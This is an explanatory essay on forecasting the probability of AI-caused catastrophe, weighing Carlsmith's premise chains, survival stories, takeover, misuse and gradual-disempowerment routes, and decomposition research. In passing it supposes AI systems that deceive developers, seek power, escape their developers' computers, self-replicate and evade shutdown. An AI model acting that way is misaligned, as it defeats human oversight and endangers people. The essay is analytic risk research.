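An unsolved problem is a route to catastrophe only if failing to solve it would be enough to cause one. *P(doom|AGI) is high*, a forum post that puts the risk at about 90% if AGI arrives, treats catastrophe as the default because four problems remain unsolved. Developers have to specify the right goals, get an AI to adopt them, prevent misuse, and deal with a world of many competing AI systems. The post argues that failing at any one of these is enough, since a superhuman AI would exploit the smallest flaw.

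A commenter replied that this had to be shown for each problem separately, with an argument that failing at that one leads to catastrophe even if people solve the other three. The commenter applied the same test to Soares's three links. The first is necessary only if humanity would probably die out with under twenty years to prepare, even if the technical problem were fairly easy and competent researchers were working on it. Believing that requires several further assumptions, such as that AI systems will by default care nothing about human survival and will pursue power ruthlessly, so the argument that any one failure is enough for catastrophe depends on all of those assumptions being true.

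The post's author replied by asking why anyone should presume safety when nobody claims to have solved even one of the four problems. This is a fair challenge to people who think survival is the default. But a forecaster who multiplies four chances of success needs evidence that failing to solve any one of the problems would be fatal, not just that all four are unsolved.

### Four survival stories

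Carlsmith asks people to believe a story in which humanity is destroyed. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask instead for a believable story in which it survives. They count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to direct their own lives as destruction, but not the mere loss of political control to AI. Their time frame is thousands of years. They describe four main ways to survive:

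| Survival story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody manages to build AI powerful enough to destroy humanity | AI is improving quickly and may speed up its own improvement |
| Cultural plateau | People ban such AI | The whole world has to agree, and anyone who breaks the ban could gain a lot |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has no reason to destroy humanity | AI and people may compete for resources and control |
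| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous AI | Small risks build up over thousands of years |

Destruction needs all four to fail. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. Each coin's weighting is the chance that the story works if the earlier ones have failed. At 50% each, the chance of destruction is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. They work through several imaginary forecasters:

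| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The pessimist gives each story nine times the chance of failing that the optimist does, so the pessimist's chance of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high. The paper mistakenly describes this as a gap in the chance of survival. The optimist puts the chance of survival at 99.99% and the pessimist puts it at 34%, a ratio of only 2.9.

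Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance must still give alignment and oversight a combined 75% chance, if neither plateau happens, to keep the risk down to 5% (0.2 × 0.25). Cappelen and colleagues think the difficulties with each story make such confidence hard to justify.

Soares's complaint about Carlsmith also applies to their method, because a cautious person who enters 50% for each of the four probabilities gets 6.25% whatever the evidence. The stories can also fail together. For instance, if alignment has failed because AI systems deceive their developers, oversight will be harder too.

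One safeguard can even weaken another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Such an accident might have led to a ban on further development. Because none happens, nobody imposes a ban, and a stronger AI destroys humanity in 2040.

*Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025) disputes the inputs, arguing that Cappelen and colleagues have not substantiated their claim that powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. Countries, for example, have conflicting goals but don't usually destroy each other. Cappelen and colleagues reply that countries deter each other because their power is comparable, whereas humanity may be unable to deter a far more powerful AI. They add that they never claimed to prove that alignment will fail, only that the difficulties make success less likely.

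### Upper and lower bounds

In a commentary on the survival stories, Dung argues that the method tends to overestimate the risk. If a forecaster overlooks a way to survive, the calculation counts the futures in which it would have worked as catastrophes. Carlsmith's method tends to underestimate the risk, because it leaves out any route to catastrophe that the forecaster overlooks. Dung therefore proposes using survival stories for an upper bound on the risk and destruction stories like Carlsmith's for a lower bound.

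Dung's example of a neglected survival story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, most or all of them misaligned, in which each stops the others from taking over. Humanity would survive without a plateau, alignment or much human oversight. A fifth story called "anything else" would make the list logically complete, but Dung points out that nobody can sensibly estimate the chance of scenarios they have not thought of.

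Cappelen and colleagues accept the new story and agree that their figure is in principle an upper bound, but they doubt that it is much too high. If you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a canceled babysitter, you might overlook one, but the real reason will probably be on your list. The analogy is weaker for AI, because people know from experience why friends miss parties, and nobody has seen a civilization survive superhuman AI. If the overlooked stories had a combined 30% chance of working after the four had failed, the moderate optimist's 6.25% would fall to 4.4%.

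They also warn that a world of many AI systems might not be safer. If aligned and misaligned systems bargain, humanity could keep a share of the world's resources. If they fight, or if aligned systems are weaker because making them safe limits their capabilities, humanity could do worse than with a single AI that had the same chance of being aligned.

The bounds hold only if the estimates behind them are sound. If each of the four stories really has a 30% chance instead of 50%, the risk is 24%, almost four times the supposed upper bound of 6.25%. Carlsmith's 5% is likewise a lower bound only for someone who accepts his six estimates. The superforecasters' estimates for the same premises multiply to 0.2%.

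Dung suggests that conflicts between the two methods can expose mistakes. The strong optimist's upper bound of 0.01% is far below Carlsmith's lower bound of 5%, so if both concern the same outcome, at least one set of estimates must be wrong. But the outcomes differ somewhat. Carlsmith's deadline is 2070, which should make his figure lower, but he counts a permanent loss of power to AI as a catastrophe even if people keep control of their private lives.

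Agreement between the moderate optimist's 6.25% and Carlsmith's 5% is weak evidence that the risk lies in that narrow range, because both bounds come from probabilities that other informed people put many times higher or lower. A forecaster who is too hopeful about alignment will set both bounds too low, and they may still look consistent.

### Takeover, misuse and gradual loss of influence

The number of routes to catastrophe also depends on whether the routes are distinct. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could be involved in killing all or almost all people by who intends the killing: a state, another institution, an individual, an AI, or nobody. Survival requires preventing all five, which Critch and Tsimerman rightly call a tautology, since the categories cover every case by definition. But the list gives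 no reason to think that any of the five is likely.

The case in which nobody intends the harm differs most from Carlsmith's. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well largely because they depend on people. Companies need workers, workers spend their wages, and states need taxpayers. If AI becomes better and cheaper at nearly all of this work, companies and governments that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

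People could lose influence over the economy even if no AI sought power and every system obeyed its owner. They might stay rich for a while, but in the worst case they could eventually no longer afford land, energy or food.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes a different slow route. She contrasts "decisive" catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until a modest shock causes a collapse. In her scenario for 2040, convincing fakes have ruined public debate, criminals attack power grids through household devices, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might survive any one of these without the others.

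This is a problem for the four survival stories. Vredenburgh, another philosopher who responded to them, argues that a technical plateau does not end an accumulative risk, because AI that never becomes very powerful can still weaken society as its use spreads. Accidents may also fail to prompt a ban if the damage stays hidden. Before the financial crisis, banks that ran short of cash could borrow from each other, so the system seemed sound until its reserves were too low. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if weak AI destroys humanity over several centuries, then by their definition no technical plateau took place. This keeps their model consistent, but the definition also makes a technical plateau less likely.

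The gradual routes also depend on chains of steps. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to live. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticizes both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. for assuming uninterrupted technical progress, feedback that only makes matters worse, and no meaningful opposition. He expects conflict over AI well before the process is complete.

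Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, which would make opposition harder. That is a reason to expect opposition to struggle, but it doesn't show that every attempt in every country would fail, as would have to happen for the permanent, global outcome they describe.

The table shows which prerequisites the three kinds of route share. It uses Kulveit and colleagues' version of the gradual route.

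| Prerequisite | Takeover by AI | Deliberate misuse | Gradual loss of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI that outperforms people at a wide range of work | Probably | No, one dangerous skill could be enough | Yes |
| AI that seeks power against its developers' wishes | Yes | No | No |
| People who intend the harm | No | Yes | No |
| Heavy reliance on AI across society | No, but it would help | No | Yes |
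| Failure to stop the process in time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Damage that nobody can reverse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Closing one route does not close the others. Perfect alignment would prevent a takeover, but could make gradual loss of influence more likely because companies would be more willing to hand work to AI. The routes still share their last two prerequisites, and a competent response from governments would reduce the risk from all three. Suppose each route has a 10% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 27%. If all three instead require governments to fail, which has a 20% chance, and each then has an independent 50% chance, the chance of at least one is 17.5%.

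A forecaster also has to avoid counting the same future under more than one route. For example, AI systems might gain some influence slowly and then seize the rest by force, or terrorists might release an AI that escapes their control. To avoid double counting, Dung estimates the probability of each route on the assumption that the earlier ones on the list did not happen, and then adds the results.

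Carlsmith gives a 52% chance that his first two premises both hold: people can build advanced planning AI, and they have strong incentives to do so. The catastrophe he describes accounts for about 5 percentage points of that, which leaves 47 for futures where both premises hold but that catastrophe doesn't happen. If one in ten of those futures ended in catastrophe by another route, a gradual and permanent loss of human influence, the total risk would rise from about 5% to about 10%.

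## How to decompose a forecast

Splitting a forecast into parts should help if people know more about the parts than about the whole. Researchers have tested this since the 1970s, but mostly on questions about quantities, such as sales or populations, and rarely on chains of probabilities.

### Experiments on quantities

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 students up to five problems, such as how many packs of Polaroid color film Americans used in 1970. About half estimated each answer directly. The others estimated its parts, which for the film problem included the US population, the size of the average family and the share of families with a camera.

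The researchers made 13 comparisons across three groups of students. The decomposed estimates were significantly better in nine and worse in one. In one group, the median direct estimate for the film was off by a factor of 21 and the median decomposed estimate by a factor of 2. The gains tended to be largest on the least familiar subjects. For the weight of the country's tobacco production, 64% of direct estimates were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of decomposed ones.

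*Judgmental Decomposition* (1994) found that decomposition helped only on certain problems. MacGregor and Armstrong collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Six had answers in the millions or billions, and decomposition improved the estimates for five of them. For the number of car accidents in a year, it cut the typical error from a factor of 93 to a factor of 1.9. The other four problems had answers of about 4,000 or less, and decomposition made the estimates worse for three.

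Decomposition did worst on the number of people who move from Argentina to the United States each year, raising the typical error from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. One part was the US population, which the participants knew surprisingly poorly. They also disagreed about each part as much as about the answer itself. MacGregor and Armstrong therefore recommend decomposition only for very uncertain and extreme quantities whose parts are easier to estimate.

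In *Divide and conquer?*, Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993) asked people for a range of possible values for each of a set of almanac quantities. Splitting the quantities into parts did not significantly improve the accuracy of the middle estimates or how often the ranges contained the true value, whether the experimenters or the participants chose the parts. Direct estimates tended to be too low and decomposed ones too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, these participants had said that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, so a forecaster's sense that a part is easy to estimate is not enough reason to expect decomposition to help.

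### Experiments on probabilities

Two experiments that come closer to chains of prerequisites disagree. Wright, Saunders and Ayton (1988), in *The consistency, coherence and calibration*, had 36 people forecast real events. Combining a person's separate and conditional probabilities gave forecasts of compound events that were no better calibrated than the same person's direct forecasts. (A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.)

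*Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports a better result. Graduate business students answered 32 general knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities conditional on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate, and more consistent when the students repeated the test. The studies' results may differ because the business students could consider one question under different circumstances, as in the example of high and low electricity prices, whereas Wright's participants judged several events together.

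*There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, a forum post, notes that most other research on decomposition concerns tasks like splitting a sales trend into seasonal and random parts. It suggests that four forecasters could run a small test of multiplied probabilities in less than six hours. A comment on the post adds that people who have to split a question also think about it for longer, so any improvement might come from the extra effort.

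The same problem affects a recent test of AI forecasters. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) had an AI system forecast 500 real events with and without the answers to three to five smaller questions about each. It measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. The smaller questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132, and the improvement held in 94% of random resamples. But the system did more research when it had smaller questions to answer, and did that research two days later, when more news was available. It also used the answers as background and did not multiply them.

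In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues tested 38 prompts on four language models from 2024, with 100 questions. Without any extra research, telling the models to break an event into parts, or to build an estimate from rough guesses, made their scores slightly worse, by an amount that could easily be chance. Telling them to use Bayesian reasoning, the formal method of updating probabilities on evidence, made their scores clearly worse.

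Splitting a question into parts is more likely to improve a forecast if the parts lead the forecaster to information that the original question would not have led them to, such as the measured success rates of drug trials. Splitting does not reliably improve a forecast by itself.

### Reference classes

Reference class forecasting predicts a project's outcome without estimating its parts. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, developed this planning method from Kahneman and Tversky's work on the planning fallacy. The forecaster finds similar past projects and uses their results to predict the new one. For example, the thesis students who predicted 34 days and took 56 needed 1.65 times as long as they expected, so a similar student who predicts 20 days should plan for about 33.

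The method's great advantage is that past results already include the effects of forgotten steps, late parts and shared setbacks. For example, Bosse and colleagues found that in their questions, large institutions almost never carried out an announced plan within the next three months, so a forecaster who knew this would hardly need to study the steps involved.

The weakness of reference class forecasting is that the result depends on which class is chosen. Past carbon capture projects suggest that 88% of planned capacity will never open, while early American nuclear plants suggest 45%. A new technology may have no similar predecessors.

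A forecaster can start from a base rate and then adjust it. When Schoenegger and colleagues told their models to start from the frequency of similar past events, the Brier scores improved by 0.011 to 0.014, too little to rule out chance. Cao, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, got stronger results from a stricter version of this method. Their AI system calculates a starting probability from a quantitative model, then adjusts it for each important fact that the model leaves out.

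The adjustments apply to the odds, which are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. If the starting probability is 20%, the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Evidence that is twice as likely if the event will happen as if it won't doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of about 33%. If two facts reflect the same cause, the system has to merge them or drop one to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

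With the language model GPT-5.4, this improved the Brier score from 0.134 to 0.123 on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and from 0.103 to 0.087 on questions from Kalshi, another prediction market. The baseline was a system that searched the web and weighed the evidence in prose. Many of the questions were about share prices, cryptocurrencies and sports, which have long records to calculate from, so the results are much weaker evidence about outcomes with no record.

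### Define the outcome and its date

A forecaster has little choice but to estimate the probability of such an outcome from its parts. The steps below apply the lessons of earlier sections to AI catastrophe, using illustrative probabilities.

The forecaster should first define the outcome and its deadline, because otherwise the estimates for different parts of the forecast may refer to different things. Suppose the question is whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, given that somebody has built powerful AI by 2050, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly all cognitive work. To account for the chance that nobody builds it by then, the forecaster would multiply the answer by the probability of powerful AI by 2050, then add any risk from weaker or later systems.

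### Draw the links and look for substitutes

The next step is to mark which events must all happen (AND) and which are alternatives (OR). Omitting a prerequisite makes the forecast too high, and omitting an alternative makes it too low. Here the catastrophe could happen by any of three routes: takeover by AI, deliberate misuse, or gradual loss of control. Each route has several prerequisites, all of which must be met. A takeover, for instance, needs AI that seeks power, a failure to stop it, and irreversible damage.

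For every step, the forecaster should ask whether another event could take its place. For example, an AI could take over without escaping from its developer's computers if a company gave it access to the outside world on purpose. Multiplying by the chance of an escape would wrongly exclude those cases.

The forecaster should stop splitting a forecast when the new parts are no easier to judge than the old ones. Extra detail can also distort the estimate, because people tend to find an outcome more probable when they see more of the ways it could happen.

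### Estimate within each possible world

The forecaster should then name the causes the routes share and estimate the probability of each route separately for each state those causes could be in. This avoids having to guess how strongly the routes are correlated. In this example, the shared cause is how hard it is to make powerful AI safe. If it is hard, AI is more likely to seek power, safeguards against misuse are more likely to fail, and people are more likely to hand influence to systems they can't correct.

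| Route | If safety is easy | If safety is hard | Average at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover by AI | 2% | 30% | 16% |
| Misuse | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| Gradual loss of control | 3% | 20% | 11.5% |
| At least one of the three | 7% | 50% | 28% |

The last row assumes that the routes are independent given how hard safety is. If safety is easy, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.97, or 93%, which leaves a risk of 7%. If it is hard, the chance is 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 50%, which leaves a risk of 50%. If the two cases are equally likely, the total risk is 28%.

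A forecaster who ignored the common cause and treated the three averages as independent would get 30%, since 1 − 0.84 × 0.94 × 0.885 is 0.30. The total hardly changes because the routes are alternatives and none of them is very likely. But the single figure of 30% omits the most important feature of the forecast, which is that the risk is about seven times as high in one world as in the other.

The routes may still share other causes, such as weak governments. If weak governments made the three routes happen together as often as their probabilities allow, the risk would fall to 3% in the easy world and 30% in the hard one, or 16.5% overall. If no two routes could happen together, the overall risk would be 33.5%. A forecaster who cares about that difference should split each world again by how well governments respond.

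### Make each estimate conditional

Within a route, each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. The 30% for a takeover in the hard world could come from multiplying a 75% chance that AI seeks power, a 50% chance that nobody stops it, and an 80% chance that the damage is permanent. The 50% is then the chance that people fail to stop powerful AI, given that safety is hard and the AI is seeking power.

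Good Judgment's *Inside a Superforecaster's Toolbox* advises forecasters to break a question into parts, "estimate each one independently" and recombine the answers. This is good advice if it means thinking about each part afresh, but each estimate should still take into account what the earlier steps imply. For example, if powerful AI already seeks power, its developers' tests have probably failed, which makes the same developers less likely to notice the power-seeking in time.

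### Compare the total with a direct estimate

The forecaster should also estimate the probability of the whole outcome directly, preferably before calculating it from the parts. If the two estimates differ, some of the forecaster's beliefs must be wrong. Suppose the direct estimate is 10% and the calculated one is 28%. If the figures within each world are correct, a total of 10% would require only about a 7% chance that safety is hard. A forecaster who finds 7% absurd should raise the direct estimate, and one who finds it reasonable should stop giving the two worlds even odds. If neither change seems right, one of the figures within the worlds is probably too high.

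Averaging 10% and 28% would remove the gap without finding the mistake. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar choice on AI forecasts of related events, such as a candidate winning by at least 1% and by at least 5%. The forecasts often contradicted each other. Adjusting the numbers by the smallest amount that made them consistent improved the Brier score by 2.8%. Training a second language model to reconcile them using the reasoning behind each forecast improved it by 9.3%. Without that reasoning, the second model's improvement fell to 2.7%.

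Averaging ten repeated forecasts of the same question gave a 6.6% improvement, so part of the benefit may have come from having more forecasts. The study also concerned events that would happen within months. Still, it supports looking for the reason behind a gap before changing the numbers.

Two people who disagree can do something similar by exchanging decompositions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a forum post, suggests putting your own probabilities into someone else's decomposition to see what forecast results. It notes that correcting a flawed model is much easier than building one.

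### Allow for missing routes and a wrong model

No list of routes is complete, so the forecaster should leave some probability for unlisted ones. If these have a 1% chance in the easy world and a 5% chance in the hard one, the total rises from 28% to 30%. A second calculation that starts from the ways to survive is a useful check, because the two calculations err in opposite directions when they leave something out.

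The structure itself may also be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that this matters most when a calculation gives a very small risk. If A is the event that the argument behind the calculation is sound, the chance of a catastrophe X is:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

The calculation gives only P(X given A), the probability of X if the argument is sound. Thorstad's estimates for Carlsmith's six premises multiply to 0.00002%. If there is a 1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and the risk would then be 1%, this possibility alone adds 0.01%, which is 500 times the calculated risk. Further work on the premises would hardly change the total, so the forecaster would do better to look for mistakes in the argument.

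Model error usually matters less when the calculated risk is already substantial. Suppose the model behind the 28% estimate has a 20% chance of being badly wrong. If the risk in that case would be 10%, the overall estimate falls to 25%. If it would be 50%, the overall estimate rises to 33%.

### Vary each input

Finally, the forecaster should change one input at a time to see which ones matter. The table shows the results of decreasing and increasing each input by half.

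| Input | Total if the input is half as large | Total if it is one and a half times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that safety is hard (50%) | 18% | 39% |
| Takeover, if safety is hard (30%) | 23% | 34% |
| Gradual loss of control, if safety is hard (20%) | 25% | 31% |
| Misuse, if safety is hard (10%) | 27% | 30% |
| All three routes, if safety is easy | 27% | 30% |

The chance that safety is hard matters about twice as much as any other input. Arguing about whether misuse has a 5% or a 15% chance if safety is hard would be a poor use of time.

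The next step is to identify evidence that would help show whether safety is hard or easy. Suppose that by 2030 a careful test has a 60% chance of catching AI seeking power if safety is hard, and a 10% chance if it is easy. A positive result would raise the probability that safety is hard from 50% to 86%, and the total risk from 28% to 43%. A negative result would lower the total risk to 20%, so either result would change the forecast much more than most AI news would.

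### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a method for finding questions like this one. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three superforecasters and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. They asked each person to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then to name events that would substantially change that estimate. The interviews produced 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters estimated the chance of each event and how their view of the risk would change if it did or didn't happen.

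From these answers, the researchers calculated each question's value of information, which depends on how much the answer could change a forecast and how likely that change is. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 10%. One event has a 1% chance of happening and would raise the forecast to 50%. Another has a 30% chance and would raise it to 20%. Including the fall in the forecast if the event doesn't happen, learning whether the first event happens would move the forecast by an average of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6 for the second. The second event is therefore more useful to watch, even though it would raise the forecast less.

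The table shows the superforecasters' ratings of some of the questions, as a percentage of the value of simply learning whether AI causes extinction.

| Question | Source | Value of information |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI cause large-scale deaths, with an ineffective response, by 2050? | Interviews | 6.3% |
| Do AI systems take important rights or freedoms from many people by 2030? | Interviews | 3.6% |
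| How large is the revenue from deep learning by 2030? | Interviews | 1.7% |
| Do developers have to disable a power-seeking AI, at a cost of over $5 million, by 2050? | Interviews | 1.6% |
| Does a project to align superhuman AI succeed? | Forecasting platforms | 0.3% |
| Does AI pass a strict version of the Turing test? | Forecasting platforms | 0.3% |

The second question has precise conditions, which would be met if, for example, AI systems froze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year.

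Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular questions from forecasting platforms. The platforms had not chosen their questions for this purpose, and only eight people rated them, often very quickly. The experts cared more than the superforecasters about whether developers succeed in aligning AI, while the superforecasters looked for concrete harm. But all the experts were worried about AI and the superforecasters were relatively skeptical, so the difference may reflect their views of the risk more than their training.

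### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute also brought together people who disagreed about AI risk to find out why they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes the project, which took place in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. Eleven were skeptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), and the other eleven were experts concerned about AI. Over eight weeks, they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

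| Median estimate | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, after the project | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two sides hardly converged, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the project's arguments. Misunderstanding probably does not explain the continued disagreement, since each side could summarize the other's case well.

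Both groups expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, but they disagreed about how soon it would far exceed people at everything, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The gap between their risk estimates nearly disappeared when they considered 1,000 years and a wider range of bad outcomes, including very low well-being. Much of the dispute about the size of the risk was therefore about its timing and severity, which a forecaster could easily miss without specifying a precise outcome and date.

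One of the best questions for both sides was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could do things like copy itself and avoid being shut down. Finding these abilities would worry the skeptics, who trusted demonstrations more than theory, while not finding them would reassure the concerned group, because AI would have progressed for years without them. Apart from this question, the concerned group would respond most to progress in alignment, and the skeptics to new lethal technologies or harmful power-seeking by AI. Neither side would change its views much in response to news about AI's near-term economic effects or most of its other abilities.

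Even one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7 for a typical pair. This is partly because the groups started from different assumptions. The skeptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group thought of the large mammals that died out after humans arrived.

The institute reports that the concerned participants put more trust in arguments with many logical steps. A commenter objected that the concerned group's summary began by claiming that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, which would mean that the skeptics are relying on a long chain. The two groups assumed different default outcomes, much as Soares and Carlsmith did.

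### Whether such probabilities should guide policy

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not use these estimates at all. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) argues that a forecaster can justify a probability in only three ways:

- By past cases. Insurers can count car accidents, but nothing resembles extinction by AI closely enough. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution reveal little about whether people will lose control of superhuman AI.
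- By a reliable theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from asteroids because the relationship between an asteroid's size and how often one hits the Earth follows a known pattern. Nobody has such a theory for technological progress and politics.
- By personal judgment. Here the estimates differ enormously. In a 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it close to zero.

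Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good forecasting record can't show whom to believe about very rare events, because ordinary questions don't test those judgments. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0% to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably show which is better.

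That number depends heavily on how the test works. If both forecasters predicted the same events, about 80,000 would be enough, and if every event had a true probability below 1%, about 800 would be enough. A well-designed test could therefore catch people who exaggerate small risks, but it wouldn't show that skill at forecasting, say, bank failures carries over to AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments using such forecasts, because a government must be able to justify a rule to the people it burdens, such as those who would benefit from openly released AI models. They do not object to the forecasts as research or as help for private decisions. They also suspect the estimates are too high, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to study or forecast it.

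Molly Hickman, who worked at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that putting probabilities on such events is useful and can help policy. Numbers make it possible to track who has been right about AI progress, and governments can use them alongside scenarios and other methods. This is a good argument for forecasting the nearer steps of a decomposition, such as whether a test finds power-seeking by 2030, but a weaker one for forecasting extinction by 2100, because nobody will be able to score that forecast in time.

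Unreliable estimates don't show that the risk is small. A government that does nothing because it distrusts the numbers is acting as though the risk is low enough to ignore. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, accepts that expert guesses may be the best evidence available but argues that policymakers can also use methods for handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

A decomposition can help with this even if nobody trusts its total. In the example above, a cheap measure that is worth taking at a risk of 7% is also worth taking at 50%, so a government could adopt it without deciding whether safety is easy or hard. A very expensive measure might make sense only at 50%, so the government would first need evidence about whether safety is easy or hard, which the 28% figure doesn't provide.
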